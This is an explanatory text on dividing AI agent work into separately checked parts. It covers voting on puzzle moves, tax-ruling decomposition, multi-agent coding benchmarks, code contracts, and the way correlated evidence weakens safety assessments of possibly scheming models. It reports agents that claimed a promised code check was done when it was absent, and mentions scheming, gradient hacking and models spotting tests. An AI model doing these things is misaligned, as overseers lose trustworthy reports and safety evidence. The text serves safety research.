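If e is 1 in 1,000, requiring a lead of two votes results in about one wrong move in 998,000, and the chance of a perfect run is 35%. Requiring a lead of three reduces the error rate to about one in 997 million and raises that chance to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. The first three votes usually agreed, so most moves needed only three calls.

Longer tasks need only slightly more votes per move. At the same error rate, a 95% chance of success requires a lead of two votes for a thousand moves, three for a million and four for a billion. For s moves, the total number of votes grows roughly in proportion to s × ln s.

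The cost rises much faster if each call has to make many moves, because two votes then agree only if they match on every move. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, with the lead unchanged, the cost is multiplied by about 2.7 when each call makes 1,000 moves and by about 22,000 when it makes 10,000. These figures favor long calls, because the formula treats a model as equally reliable on its first move and its ten-thousandth.

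All these figures assume that votes fail independently. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, calculate the effect of errors that affect every vote at once. If 1% of the errors in the puzzle were of this kind, about one move in 100,000, or about ten in the whole run, would still go wrong however many votes MAKER collected.

On some tasks, a model repeats nearly all its errors from run to run. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models predict how individuals would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of people, and using five runs instead of one made no clear difference to the errors for the group it predicted worst. Meyerson and colleagues checked for repeated errors before their full run by testing 10,000 random moves twice. The model got no move wrong both times.

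### Discarding suspicious answers

MAKER also discards answers that are very long or badly formatted and queries the model again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one of these long answers, the model considered taking disk 2 out from under disk 1, counted three legal moves instead of one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit.

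In their first tests, the researchers used a program that repaired badly formatted answers. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole puzzle. With the repair program and a high length limit, this happened on far more moves. Discarding the suspicious answers removed some of these shared errors but had little effect on the average error rate.

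One move still took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some calls mistook disk 14, at the bottom of one peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. They wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split their votes between two wrong answers and probably helped the right answer win. The format check didn't catch the illegal move because it tested only whether the position listed each disk exactly once.

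### Why the moves could be separate subtasks

The moves in this puzzle depend heavily on one another, because one wrong move changes the position for every later call. Like the row of 20 switches, the puzzle has serializable subgoals and an exponentially long plan. The two solutions are the same length, and in this one the smallest disk alone moves 524,288 times.

Under this strategy, the next move depends only on the current position and the previous move, so a call given those two facts needs no other information about the earlier moves. They fit in a few lines of text, whereas a team of coding agents may share far more information than each prompt can hold.

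Anchan and Sen point out that voting can't make up for a bad handoff, since every voter works from the same incomplete message. Even with perfect voting, if one handoff in 100,000 dropped something essential, the chance of a perfect run would be about 1 in 36,000.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in every prompt, using a standard procedure that works for an even number of disks. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the next call moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move with another disk. Models often suggest this procedure themselves when they have no strategy, but no call in the run had to find it or decide how to split the puzzle. The researchers designed the run this way to test whether models can carry out a plan without also testing whether they can devise one.

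So voting could not have caught a bad plan. With 21 disks, for example, the same procedure builds the tower on the second peg instead of the third. All 2,097,151 moves could be correct under that procedure and win unanimous votes, and the puzzle would still be unsolved.

The researchers did let a model split problems itself in a small test on multiplication. GPT-4.1-mini proposed ways to break each problem into two simpler ones and combine the answers, and other calls voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But multiplication has well-known methods, so this is weak evidence of how the system would do on problems that nobody knows how to split.

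### Five ways to divide a tax ruling

A tax ruling has far fewer steps, but the last one has to bring the others together. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested five ways of organising decisions about value-added tax (VAT) on sales within and between countries. Each decision has five subtasks:

1. Classify each item on the invoice.
2. Decide which country's rules apply.
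3. Look up the tax rate.
4. Check whether the item is exempt.
5. Decide who owes the tax and how much. In some sales between businesses, a "reverse charge" makes the customer responsible for the tax instead of the supplier.

In one version, a single agent did everything. In the other four, an ordinary program gave the subtasks to one, two, three or five workers, checked the format and consistency of their records, and asked for corrections. All five versions used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the same tools. Each handled 40 invented cases five times, for 200 runs per version. A rule-based program supplied the correct answer to every subtask, so Santos could find the first error in each wrong run. The first error was never in subtask 1 or 4.

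| Who did the subtasks | Accuracy (95% interval) | Wrong runs | First error at 2 | First error at 3 | First error at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75.5% (66.5–84.0) | 49 | 30 | 0 | 19 |
| One worker | 72.0% (62.5–81.0) | 56 | 23 | 0 | 33 |
| Two workers (1–2, 3–5) | 83.0% (75.0–91.0) | 34 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| Three workers (1, 2, 3–5) | 83.0% (74.5–91.5) | 34 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Five workers | 77.0% (68.5–85.5) | 46 | 6 | 1 | 39 |

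The two intermediate splits produced the fewest errors, but the evidence for this is weak. Two workers beat one by 11 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 21, and beat five by 6 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 12.5. None of Santos's four main planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. He estimates that a proper follow-up would need about 90 cases. Using real invoices would also help, since the same program generated the cases and supplied the correct answers.

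### Correct findings and a wrong ruling

With five workers, the first error in 39 of the 46 wrong runs came at the last subtask. In those 39 runs the four earlier findings were all correct, so a checker who looked at each of them separately would have found no errors in them. The last worker made the mistake when reconciling records that other workers had written.

The three-worker version is the best comparison because it differs only in giving subtasks 3 to 5 to one worker. It made 17 such errors, while the five-worker version made 39. The gap in accuracy was especially large for sales between businesses in different countries, where the reverse charge matters. Three workers got 92% of these right and five workers got 62%, although this group had only ten cases.

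However, splitting the task can't fully explain the errors at the last subtask, because the one-worker version also had 33 errors there, even though the same worker had done all the earlier subtasks. Among runs that reached this point without an error, one worker failed about 19% of the time and five workers about 20%. The last subtask may simply be hard, and it may help to do it together with the rate and exemption checks but apart from the first two subtasks.

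### Extra tokens and extra attempts

The split versions also used more tokens, which could explain their advantage. The single agent used about 11,900 per case and the two-worker version about 14,600. Santos gave the single agent a longer prompt with worked examples and room for notes, which raised its use to about 13,200. Its accuracy rose one point to 76.5%, still 6.5 points below the two-worker version. But the interval for the difference ran from −2.5 to 16.5 points, so the extra tokens could still explain the advantage.

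Retrying helped much more than lengthening the prompt. In a separate test of fault recovery, Santos forced one call in each run to time out. The one-worker version had to start again and reached 88% accuracy, higher than any version in the main test, but it used almost three times as many tokens as before. Santos had not planned this comparison, but it suggests that more retries could be an alternative to splitting the work.

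### One wrong record

Santos also replaced one correctly formatted record in each run with a wrong one that cited a plausible rule. Accuracy fell by about 32 points with one worker, and by 46 to 49 points with two, three or five. It fell by only about 20 points with the single agent, but that comparison is unfair because the agent had already finished the rest of its answer when Santos changed the record.

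Most of these runs still passed the automatic checks. The versions with workers replaced the planted record in about 78% of cases, but the replacement could also be wrong, and later workers might already have used the original. *OrchestraBench* (2026) similarly found that errors of meaning spread further as chains of AI agents grew from three steps to seven, while tool failures did not spread.

MAKER has no special protection against this either. If a wrong position wins the vote, the next call starts from it as if it were correct. Voting makes this very unlikely when errors are independent, but it doesn't help if someone changes the position after the vote.

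### What the next worker receives

The VAT workers passed on short records containing a decision, the facts behind it and a rule. In an early version of the experiment, Santos forgot to include the invoice amounts in the information for the last subtask. With two workers, every case that required a tax amount failed as a result. He corrected the mistake and reran the main test.

After that, the last worker received every field it needed, so missing data probably doesn't explain its 39 errors. It still had a harder job than a call in MAKER, where the puzzle's position and a simple rule determine the next move. For the tax ruling, the last worker had to work out how a classification, a jurisdiction, a rate and an exemption fit together. An overseer can check that the interface is complete without knowing whether the next worker will use the information correctly.

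*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on what happens when the interface leaves something out. It compares workers that received short messages with a single agent that followed the same list of subtasks but kept all the information. Splitting the work helped all three models tested in a household task where one worker only had to tell the next where an object was, but hurt all three in an office task where later steps needed exact details such as email addresses and timestamps.

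Travel plans also received two scores. One covered mostly local matters, such as whether the accommodation was valid, and the other covered requirements for the whole trip. For the strongest model, splitting the work raised the local score by 2.8 percentage points but lowered the whole-trip score by 23.3. Someone who checked only the local score would have concluded that splitting improved the plans. The weaker models improved on both scores, probably because they had more trouble with long contexts.

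*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that every multi-agent arrangement it tested did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on sequential planning tasks. MAKER succeeded on the Tower of Hanoi, which is also completely sequential, so the order of the steps alone doesn't explain such failures. MAKER could pass on the entire state in a few lines and had a reliable rule for choosing the next move.

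### How large to make each piece

Anchan and Sen turn this trade-off into a formula. Let h be the added risk of failure from one handoff, and let a be the amount by which the risk of an error rises with each extra step in a worker's context. If a rises steadily and the task is long, the best number of steps per worker is about

m = √(2h / a).

If a handoff adds a 2% risk and each extra step adds 0.2%, a worker should do four or five steps before handing over. If a long context does no harm, splitting only adds risk. If handoffs lose nothing, as in MAKER, one step per worker is best.

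Anchan and Sen tested the underlying model on ledgers in which some entries refer to earlier ones only by number, so the handoff notes have to include the amounts. After measuring the two kinds of risk separately, they predicted that workers who each handled five entries would outperform a single agent on ledgers longer than about ten entries. The workers did better at 20, 50 and 100 entries, and their success rates were within nine percentage points of the predictions. Anchan and Sen did not try ledgers shorter than 20 entries, so they have not confirmed where the advantage begins. They also used only one AI model.

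Adding layers of management also loses useful findings. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, modelled systems in which agents pass findings up to a manager, who passes a selection to the next level. Each level cut the number of useful findings that reached the top to about 54% of what it would otherwise have been, partly because one instruction in sixteen sent a worker in the wrong direction. With figures from real systems, the best number of levels was two or three. Splitting work into smaller pieces may make it easier for an overseer to check, but if this requires another level of management, nearly half of the useful findings that would have reached the top may be lost.

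## Software written and verified in parts

Interactions are easier to study in software than in most office work, because anyone can put the parts together and run the result. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives a small example. A program reads prices from a database and writes new prices to it. Two AI agents start from the same version of the program, and neither sees the other's work. One speeds up reading by keeping a copy of each price in memory, and changes the update function so that it also deletes the old copy. The other adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database.

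Both changes work alone, and version-control software merges them without finding a conflict. But when someone uses the new function to cut a price from 100 to 80, the program still shows 100, because nothing deleted the old copy in memory. Keeping copies in memory meant that every update had to delete the old one, and the agent writing the bulk update had no way of knowing that.

Xia and colleagues counted such failures by running the same tests on each patch (one agent's set of changes) alone and on the two patches merged. They counted a test only if it passed with each patch alone and failed with both. They took 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a toolkit for building websites, and had agents write the changes again. In 834 runs, they found one pair of patches that failed in this way.

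Their first count of interactions was too high, partly because they had run only each patch's own tests on it before merging. If one patch broke a test for the other task, the failure appeared only at the merge and looked like an interaction. A local checker can catch these cases by also running the other task's tests on each patch.

Xia and colleagues then designed tasks that would conflict. One patch renamed a Django function, added a required argument or changed its return type, while an agent unaware of the change wrote code using the old version. After the two pieces of work were merged, 105 of 108 runs failed. When the agent first received a message describing the finished change, 89 of 108 runs avoided the problem. Neither the historical changes nor these tasks give a realistic failure rate, since people had already reviewed the historical changes and the researchers had designed the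 tasks to break.

### Two agents building two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work that overlaps but can fit together. Each of its 652 tasks starts from a real open-source program and asks two agents to add one new feature each. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote a joint solution for every set of features to make sure they were compatible. The agents work on separate copies of the program and can message each other at any time. An automatic process then merges their code and runs the tests for both features.

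For comparison, a single agent built both features. The table shows how many of the 652 tasks succeeded.

| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 | 87 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 41 | 30 |

In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues looked at pairs in which each agent could build its own feature alone. The best models still failed on about half of these pairs when the agents worked together. Under the same constraints, pairs of human developers completed about nine tasks in ten, compared with three in ten for agents, so the tasks themselves can be split.

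The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, but this did not help them finish more tasks. With GPT-5, messages raised the share of tasks that passed after an ordinary merge from 13.9% to 20.4%, but once the researchers added tools that resolve simple merge conflicts, the share was 27.9% with or without messages. The agents had mostly used messages to agree on who would edit which lines. In one case, two agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed which parameter values their code should use, and the merged program failed.

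Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. One agent promised a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it was done, but the merged code did not contain it. Its partner could not have found out, because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered.

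On a smaller set of 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Better organisation may close much of the gap. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, built a system in which agents propose working rules after repeated problems, such as "someone must review every change to a shared function". Once the team adopts a rule, the software helps enforce it. On 47 CooperBench tasks, a pair of agents using the system completed 28, and a single agent with the same model completed 26. The difference is too small to show that the pair was better, but the pair no longer did worse. Du and colleagues also excluded 183 CooperBench tasks as broken, so the totals in the table probably understate what the agents could do.

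In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues gave rules from earlier teams to new agents working on new software. Their programs behaved correctly in 25.4% of cases without the rules, 34.6% when the agents could read them, and 41.2% when software also enforced them. The gain from enforcement is consistent with CooperBench, where agents broke promises that nothing forced them to keep.

Another approach is to prevent collisions before work starts. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a scheduling problem. Agents that run at the same time get parts of the program that don't overlap, and an agent that changes a shared function merges before any agent that uses it. This works only if the descriptions of what each agent will touch are accurate and the agents stay within them. In the price example, the agents could have edited separate files and still produced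 the stale price, because the problem was a rule about the data rather than a shared line of code.

### Sixteen agents and one kernel

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much larger project, which Carlini ran at Anthropic in early 2026. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one from scratch over two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

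The team had no manager. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, worked on its own copy of the program, merged in the others' changes and then moved on. While the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, each agent could pick a different one.

The method stopped working because the kernel was a single giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes, so having sixteen agents didn't help.

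Carlini used GCC, an established compiler that already builds Linux correctly, to help the agents make progress again. He wrote a program that compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel then worked, the selected files were fine. If it didn't, the fault was somewhere in the selection, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of those files with GCC instead. Agents with different selections found different bugs, so they could work at the same time.

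Unlike a local check, this tests each file inside a complete, running kernel, which is possible only because GCC supplies trusted versions of all the other files. An overseer could do something similar wherever a reliable but slower or more expensive method already exists, by replacing a few parts of a known good result with the AI system's parts. But most work that is too hard to check directly has no known good result to start from.

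The method is also weak at finding parts that fail only in combination. Suppose each file has a 10% chance of being selected. A file that is faulty by itself will be selected in 10% of runs. Two files that work separately but fail together will both be selected in only 1% of runs, and a group of three in 0.1%. Carlini did find such pairs after every file had passed separately, and had to use delta debugging to track them down.

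A tester can narrow down the cause of a failure by repeatedly shrinking the failing set and checking that it still fails. Suppose 1,000 files fail together, but neither half fails alone. If a single pair is responsible, each half must contain one file of the pair. The tester can keep the whole first half and repeatedly halve the second until one file is left, then keep that file and narrow the first half the same way. This takes about 20 builds, whereas testing every pair would take 499,500. The search can start only after someone has seen the whole set fail.

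Near the end of the project, new features also frequently broke functions that had been working. Carlini added automatic tests to stop agents from submitting changes that broke existing code, much as HACKER protected the subgoals it had achieved. Even so, he reports that fixes and new features often broke working code, and that he tried hard to remove several of the compiler's remaining limitations but did not fully succeed.

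### Which jobs gain from more agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared one agent with several kinds of team, given the same total computation. Teams did best on financial analysis, where a single agent scored 34.9% on average and a team with a coordinator scored 63.1%. One agent could read the news, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could look at its operations, and none needed the others' results until the end.

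On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, a single agent solved 52.2% and every kind of team did worse, solving between 44.4% and 51.1%. These figures come from only 20 bugs per arrangement, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. The study also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a set of tasks, because the losses from coordination then outweighed the possible gains.

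Models have improved a lot since then. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had newer OpenAI models build whole programs, either alone or with the option of delegating work to copies of themselves. Delegation raised the pass rate on hidden tests by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. For the same money, a single agent did as well or better.

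The teams' apparent lead depended on the kind of test. After five minutes, the teams had passed 47.2% of the tests that check each module (a separate section of the program) by itself, and the single agents had passed 16.9%. Neither had passed any of the tests that run the complete program, because nobody had yet written the file that connects the modules. The teams finished that file later than the single agents, after a median of 11.6 minutes compared with 9.0. An overseer who watched only the module tests would see rapid progress before there was a program to run.

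The teams gained more on hard tasks, but much of the gain seems to have come from extra checking. Single agents tended to stop as soon as their own tests passed, and those tests could be very narrow. For example, one agent rebuilding a database tool never connected it to a database. On another database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the hidden tests alone and 77% with a team. When Lyu and colleagues told a single agent, in one sentence, to try every function of the original program before writing its own version, it passed 75%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and a team added only two percentage points.

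### What each part needs and promises

Knowing that two pieces of code conflict may not be enough to repair them. In an example from *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents wrote parts of the same program, and one stored the students as a list while the other stored them as a lookup table. A third agent then merged the parts. Its code passed 30 of 31 tests when it had a full description of what each function was supposed to do, but two when it had only the functions' names and inputs and an accurate report of the conflicts. This is a single case, but the result makes sense because an agent can't tell which part should change just from knowing that the two disagree.

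A contract supplies that information by stating what a part needs from the rest of the program and what it guarantees in return. Parts fit together if each need is met by another part's guarantee or by something true from the start. This method is also called assume-guarantee reasoning, because a checker assumes that a part's needs are met and then confirms that its guarantee holds.

Consider a program that adds up the digits of a number and then takes the square root of the total, rounded down. For 7,945 the digits add up to 25, so the answer is 5. The program has two functions:

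| Function | Needs | Promises |
|---|---|---|
| digitSum(n) | n is at least 0 | The result is at least 0 |
| root(x) | x is at least 0 | The result is the largest whole number whose square is at most x |

Someone can check digitSum without reading root, and root without reading digitSum. They must also check that digitSum guarantees what root requires. It does, because root receives digitSum's result, which is at least 0. Developers can later rewrite the inside of digitSum completely without rechecking root, as long as digitSum still meets its guarantee.

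*Local Success Does Not Compose* uses digitSum to show what happens if someone forgets to include the promise in the contract. The function still works and never returns a negative number. But a verifier such as Dafny, a programming language with a built-in contract checker, relies on a function's contract when it checks the code that calls it. The contract no longer rules out a negative result, so the verifier rejects the combined program. This mistake is on the safe side, because the overseer loses a good program instead of accepting a bad one.

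A contract would also have exposed the stale price. The function that reads prices guarantees the current price, but after the change this guarantee holds only if every update deletes the old copy. The bulk update guarantees only that it writes new prices to the database, so a checker can find the mismatch without running the program. However, the agent that added the copies would have had to write down the new requirement. Dafny also lets a contract list the data that a function may change. If digitSum has no permission to change prices, a checker can rule out that kind of clobbering without looking at the code that handles prices.

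### When two parts rely on each other

Contracts need an extra condition if each part depends on the other's promise. Suppose one function tests whether a whole number is even and another tests whether it is odd:

- isEven(n) returns "yes" if n is 0, and otherwise returns the result of isOdd(n − 1).
- isOdd(n) returns "no" if n is 0, and otherwise returns the result of isEven(n − 1).

Someone checking isEven has to assume that isOdd is correct, and vice versa. This circularity is harmless because the answer for 6 depends on the answer for 5, which depends on the answer for 4, and so on down to 0, where neither function needs the other.

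Now suppose isEven(n) returns the opposite of isOdd(n), and isOdd(n) returns the opposite of isEven(n). Each is still correct if the other is, so both would pass the same checks. But each function keeps calling the other with the same number, so the program never finishes and neither function returns an answer. To rule this out, the checker also needs some quantity that gets smaller with every call and can't shrink forever, as n does in the working version. Dafny contracts have a clause for specifying this quantity.

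In systems meant to run forever, each part's guarantee can instead depend on what the other parts did earlier. Suppose two controllers each manage a water tank, and each is guaranteed to keep its own tank below the limit if the other tank was below the limit one second earlier. If both tanks start below the limit, they stay below it. But if each guarantee depends on the other tank's level at the same moment, both tanks can exceed the limit at once without either controller violating its guarantee, because neither guarantee applies when the other tank is over the limit.

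The two conference organisers were in the same kind of loop, because each was waiting for the other to start.

### Verified functions and unverified programs

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, tested whether language models can write contracts that fit together. They removed the contracts from 400 working Dafny programs, each with two to five functions, and asked models to write new ones that the verifier would accept for the whole program. No program had functions that call each other in a loop, so the test did not cover the circular case.

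Models had succeeded more than 58% of the time on earlier tests with single functions. The best model succeeded on only 2% of the 300 combined programs in which each function feeds the next, even with eight attempts at each, and most models stayed below 1%.

Some drop is unavoidable, because every function has to pass. If each had an independent 58% chance, a program with three functions would pass about 20% of the time. The actual results were far worse. But the functions were also harder than those in the earlier tests, so a poor fit between contracts may not explain the whole difference.

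Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted 900 failures by cause in an earlier version of the study. In 39%, the contracts were too weak, too strong or otherwise inconsistent, often because what one function guaranteed did not cover what the next one required. In 22%, the contracts or supporting notes contradicted the code itself. Another 14% came from faulty step-by-step arguments, such as those about what stays true each time a loop repeats. The rest included syntax errors and checks that ran out of time.

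These scores are a poor guide to what AI systems can do now, because the 2025 version tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are long out of date. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that newer models did substantially better on DafnyBench, an older single-function test on which the best model originally scored about 68%. But models taking that test fill in missing hints in programs that already have contracts, so a high score does not show that they can write contracts for functions that depend on one another.

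### Proofs built from lemmas

Mathematicians divide long proofs into lemmas, which are smaller results that they prove separately and then use in the main argument. Take the claim that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. Three people could each prove one lemma:

- n³ − n is divisible by 2.
- n³ − n is divisible by 3.
- Any number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6.

Lemmas, like the sub-claims in a debate, can be proved in any order, and nobody has to recheck a finished one. If someone later changes a definition that a lemma uses, its proof needs checking again, but a computer can do that automatically.

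The last lemma is the combining rule, and it gets a proof like the others. The plan for the weekend in Lisbon lacked that step. If the lemmas are written in a language such as Lean, a computer also checks that they match. Suppose one person proves divisibility by 2 only for even values of n. The proof is correct, but it does not cover every whole number, so the computer won't accept it in place of the lemma the main argument needs.

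A computer can check every step of a long proof, while a debate judge can only sample them. If the proof passes, the final statement almost certainly follows from its definitions and starting assumptions.

But the statement may not mean what its reader thinks. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the computer will accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0 if 3 and 5 are treated as natural numbers. Programs have the same problem when a contract is too weak. The promise in the table is only that digitSum's result is at least 0. A version that returns 0 for every number keeps that promise, so the verifier will accept it together with root.

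An overseer can catch this by writing a contract for the whole program, such as "for any n of at least 0, return the rounded-down square root of the sum of n's digits". The version that always returns 0 would then fail, because nobody could prove that the program meets this contract. The verifier would also reject the correct version of digitSum until someone strengthened digitSum's own contract to say that the result is the sum of the digits.

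This greatly reduces what a person has to read. A program might contain hundreds of functions, each with its own contract, and some of those contracts might be strange or badly chosen. The overall contract still holds as long as the verifier accepts the whole program, so the overseer only has to read that contract and the definitions it uses. The same is true of a theorem that depends on hundreds of lemmas.

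The overall contract still has to include everything that matters. Carlini's team needed its compiler to fit one piece of Linux's startup code for ordinary PCs into 32 kilobytes. The compiler could produce correct instructions, but they took up more than 60 kilobytes, so the agents had it call GCC for that step. A proof that the compiler translates every program correctly would not have revealed the problem unless the contract also included the size limit.

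## A safety assessment assembled from separately reviewed studies

A verifier can check a whole program against one contract, but nobody knows how to write such a contract for "this new AI model is safe". Developers have to infer whether the model is safe from many studies, none of which settles the question alone. Bowkis and colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that each study can be sound while the overall assessment is badly overconfident.

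Under the plan considered here, each generation of AI agents helps assess the next. The result is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the model, and it helps assess its successor. Researchers can't safely release the model to see whether it does serious harm, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and probes of the model's internal workings.

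In the main example, ten papers each give some evidence that the new model isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading at once. A reviewer who reads one paper may notice the assumption, find it reasonable and approve the paper. Ten reviewers can all do this correctly without any of them asking what happens to the other nine papers if the theory fails.

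### What a shared assumption costs

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Before any tests, there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. A safe model always passes, and each of ten tests misses a dangerous model 30% of the time. The model passes all ten.

If the tests fail independently, a dangerous model gets through all of them with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. The remaining risk is

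0.1 × 0.3¹⁰ / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3¹⁰),

which is about 1 in 1.5 million.

Now suppose the tests share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that all ten miss a dangerous model if it is. The chance that all ten miss for unrelated reasons is too small to matter, so the remaining risk is about

0.1 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1),

or 1.1%. That is nearly 17,000 times higher.

The table varies the chance that the assumption is false. In every row, each test by itself still misses a dangerous model 30% of the time. (In the 10% row, for example, it misses 22% of the time when the assumption holds.)

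| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Remaining risk after ten passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1.5 million |
| 1% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 30%, so the tests always miss together | 3.2% |

In the last row, ten tests lower the risk exactly as much as one. In the 10% row, a hundred more tests of the same kind would leave the risk at 1.1%, but one test that doesn't rely on the assumption would lower it to about 0.7%, even if it missed 60% of dangerous models.

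Dung and Mai (2025) draw the same lesson for AI safety methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, where they argue that a less reliable method is often the better investment if it fails for different reasons from the rest. They compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods that are easiest to adopt (training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one) are vulnerable to the same five conditions. The comparison rests on argument, not experiments, and they call it exploratory.

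### Where the correlation comes from

Bowkis and colleagues name other links between the studies besides shared weights, training data and methods. Agents may pick up the same biases from whatever system rewarded them in training, the people who review the research have blind spots in common, and the studies can rest on the same assumptions and concepts. It is easy to see that two papers use the same technique for looking inside a model, but there may be other links that nobody has thought of.

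The links can also change suddenly. A new model might learn gradient hacking, deliberately influencing how training changes it. Every paper that assumed this wouldn't happen would then fail at the same time. The calculation should therefore use the probability that the assumption is false *if the model is dangerous*. That probability could be much higher than the assumption's track record suggests, because the record comes from earlier and weaker models.

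A commenter on a summary by Bowkis and colleagues compared this to the pricing of complex debt before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated how often defaults would occur together using data from a period when house prices only rose. Each model was correct for that period, but the combined estimate was catastrophically wrong once prices fell. The commenter doubted that any better way of combining the same evidence would have caught the mistake.

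Using separate authors doesn't guarantee independence either. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone.

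### Why AI-written research may be worse

People make correlated mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make the problem worse. Copies of one model have more in common with each other than human researchers do. They can also produce far more studies, so reviewers have more links between studies to find and less time to look for them.

Their other reasons concern mistakes that reviewers are unlikely to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors people notice. Agents make some mistakes that a person would not think of, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. People may also be unable to understand some arguments about very capable systems. If an agent invents the measure of safety that later studies use, any flaw in it affects all of them. Researchers in other sciences usually find such errors through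 later work, but in AI safety the first clear sign could be a dangerous model already in use.

Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how correlated AI research is. The nearest evidence comes from panels of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families say how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If n judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they are worth about

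n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. Here r was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independence would have implied 99.99%.

Better models do not seem to fix this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. All three were more than 90% accurate, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet that mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models by themselves (91.5% against 93.3%), so more independence is not always worth a loss in accuracy. Judging short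 answers is very different from safety research, and the figures may not carry over.

### Why checking every pair is not enough

An overseer might look for correlation by comparing the studies two at a time. This can miss it completely. Take three yes-or-no variables. The first two are fair coin tosses, and the third is "yes" if they match and "no" if they differ. Four cases are possible, each with a probability of 25%:

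| First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes |

Suppose three studies each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous model. Knowing whether one study misses it doesn't help predict whether another will, but any two results determine the third, because the third study misses the model exactly when the first two both miss it or both catch it. All three then miss it 25% of the time, twice the 12.5% that full independence implies. A consistency check can behave like the third study. It raises an alarm only when two measurements disagree, so it depends on both together even if it shows no link with either one alone.

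The damage can be much larger with ten tests. Suppose that, for a dangerous model,

- all ten tests miss with probability 3.75%,
- exactly three miss, chosen at random, with probability 70%, and
- exactly two miss, chosen at random, with probability 26.25%.

Each test still misses 30% of the time. Any two tests both miss 9% of the time, exactly 30% of 30%, so an overseer who examined all 45 pairs would find no correlation. But the remaining risk after ten passes is about 0.4%, more than 6,000 times the estimate for independent tests.

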